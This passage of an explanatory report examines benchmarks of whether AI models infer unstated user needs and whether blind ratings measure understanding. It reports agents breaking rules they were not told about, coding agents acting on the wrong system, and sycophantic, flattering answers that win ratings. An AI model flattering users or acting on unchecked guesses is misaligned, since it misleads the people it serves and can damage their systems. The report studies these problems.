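Each difference is close to what chance could produce, but all four are in the same direction. Differences between generations were larger and less regular. GPT-5 passed 44.9% of the tasks, its successor GPT-5.1 passed 20.5%, and GPT-5.2 passed 33.7%. The drop from GPT-5 to GPT-5.1 is more than twice as large as any difference in the table. GPT-4.1, the cheaper model that OpenAI had given developers to replace GPT-4.5, passed 18.5%.

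Sirdeshmukh and Wetter conclude that this ability may depend more on what developers emphasise in training than on scale. Their results support a role for both, since nothing suggests that GPT-5.1 did worse because it was smaller. More reasoning added only about 1.5 points for GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5 and nothing for the other models.

The pass rates don't measure how often models miss unstated needs in ordinary use, because Sirdeshmukh and Wetter kept a task only if at least one leading model failed it and at least one passed. They also decided what a user would expect. Two experts checked each task, but people may disagree about whether a phone assistant should change settings that nobody mentioned.

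In *AM-Bench*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared complete and incomplete versions of the same request. They made the goal, context or rules of 48 computer tasks ambiguous, or removed them. For example, they replaced a precise request to count the lines in a file with a request for a suitable summary. They tested five models in four harnesses, the programs that give a model its information and carry out its actions. A run succeeded if the agent finished the original task without breaking its rules.

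Agents succeeded in 76.5% of runs when the request was complete, 25.0% when the goal was ambiguous and 12.5% when it was absent. When the rules were absent, agents finished 77.5% of the tasks, but in every one of those runs they broke a rule they hadn't been told about. A person might well have done the same, so that result is weak evidence about judgement.

The two OpenAI models, GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.6 Luna, also went from best on complete requests to worst, on average, on incomplete ones, where they succeeded 17.0% and 13.6% of the time. DeepSeek's V4 Flash succeeded on 24.8% of incomplete requests and its V4 Pro on 19.5%, although the names suggest that Pro is the bigger model. The higher-tier model did better in the OpenAI family but worse in the DeepSeek family.

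These rates may be unfair to models that ask what the user wants, because the researchers never answered, which usually left the task unfinished. Huang and colleagues therefore estimated how agents would have done with answers. Whenever an agent asked a question, they replaced its result with the average for the same model and harness on the complete request. The success rate on requests that left out the goal rose from 12.5% to 36.6%, but the models' average ranking stayed the same.

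How often agents asked before acting depended more on the harness, the software around the model, than on the model itself. When requests were incomplete, agents asked in 26.6% of runs in a harness called NullClaw, compared with 8.5% to 10.7% in the other three. A user who finds an assistant considerate because it asks first may therefore be responding to the harness rather than the model.

Models sometimes need to ask users for missing information because they cannot infer it. *Automatically Evolving Prompt Guidelines for Task-Specific Optimization* (2026) found that incomplete prompts greatly reduced performance, and that models could recover little of the loss without information from the user. When guidelines helped models ask for what was missing, accuracy on a set of incomplete mathematics problems rose by 14 points. Better judgement here means recognising when a guess is not good enough,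 and knowing more facts does not necessarily help a model do that.

Guessing can also do damage. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (2026) tested five combinations of model and coding tool on instructions for managing computer systems. When it was unclear which system an instruction referred to, agents often acted on the wrong one. Hints about how much harm an action could do had only a weak effect.

### What blind ratings measure

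Hiding the models' names prevents people's expectations about a model from influencing their ratings. Many people who praised GPT-4.5 knew they were using OpenAI's largest and most expensive model. Karpathy worried that such impressions leave too much room for confirmation bias, and the result of his blind poll suggests he was right.

However, blind votes do not show why people prefer an answer. In TechRadar's *ChatGPT 4.5 understands subtext, but it doesn't feel like an enormous leap*, a reviewer asked GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o who had won the 2023 Oscar for best actress and what made the performance stand out. Both correctly named Michelle Yeoh and made many of the same points. The reviewer preferred GPT-4.5's answer partly because GPT-4o had used an essay format with a numbered list. That reason is fair, but it concerns presentation more than understanding.

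Developers can change how a model presents its answers without making it larger. In January 2026, OpenAI made GPT-5.2 Instant more conversational by changing its system prompt, the standing instructions given to a model before the user's message. In May, it updated GPT-5.5 Instant to give fewer answers that were too long or full of bullet points. Such changes can raise ratings because people respond to style as well as content.

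Karpathy said that companies had begun to overfit to Chatbot Arena's public rankings, in some cases by using them in training. A model can then rise in the rankings because it has learned what these particular voters like.

An average preference also hides differences between people. Surge AI, which sells human ratings to AI developers, had evaluators compare GPT-5 with the older GPT-4o and explain their choices. The evaluators slightly preferred GPT-4o. The company described GPT-4o as a "sycophantic friend" and GPT-5 as a "polite professional", and evaluators found that both could read like a self-help pamphlet. VentureBeat's *This website lets you blind test GPT-5 vs GPT-4o* reports that users of a public blind test were also split. Some users want comfort and others want advice, so a newer model can suit one group better while disappointing the other. Neither result shows that GPT-5 understood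 people less well.

Mowshowitz responded to Karpathy's poll by saying that most people have no taste. He may be right about poetry, but anyone who rejects the voters' judgement needs another standard to show that GPT-4.5 is better, such as blind ratings by experienced editors.

Ratings show which answers people like, but they reveal much less about whether a model understood what someone meant. To test that, the person who wrote the message should record what they wanted before seeing any answers. Researchers could then check whether each answer met that need, using answers of similar length and format. Asking people to rate the answers again a week later would help catch flattery, which is pleasant to read but may not have been useful.
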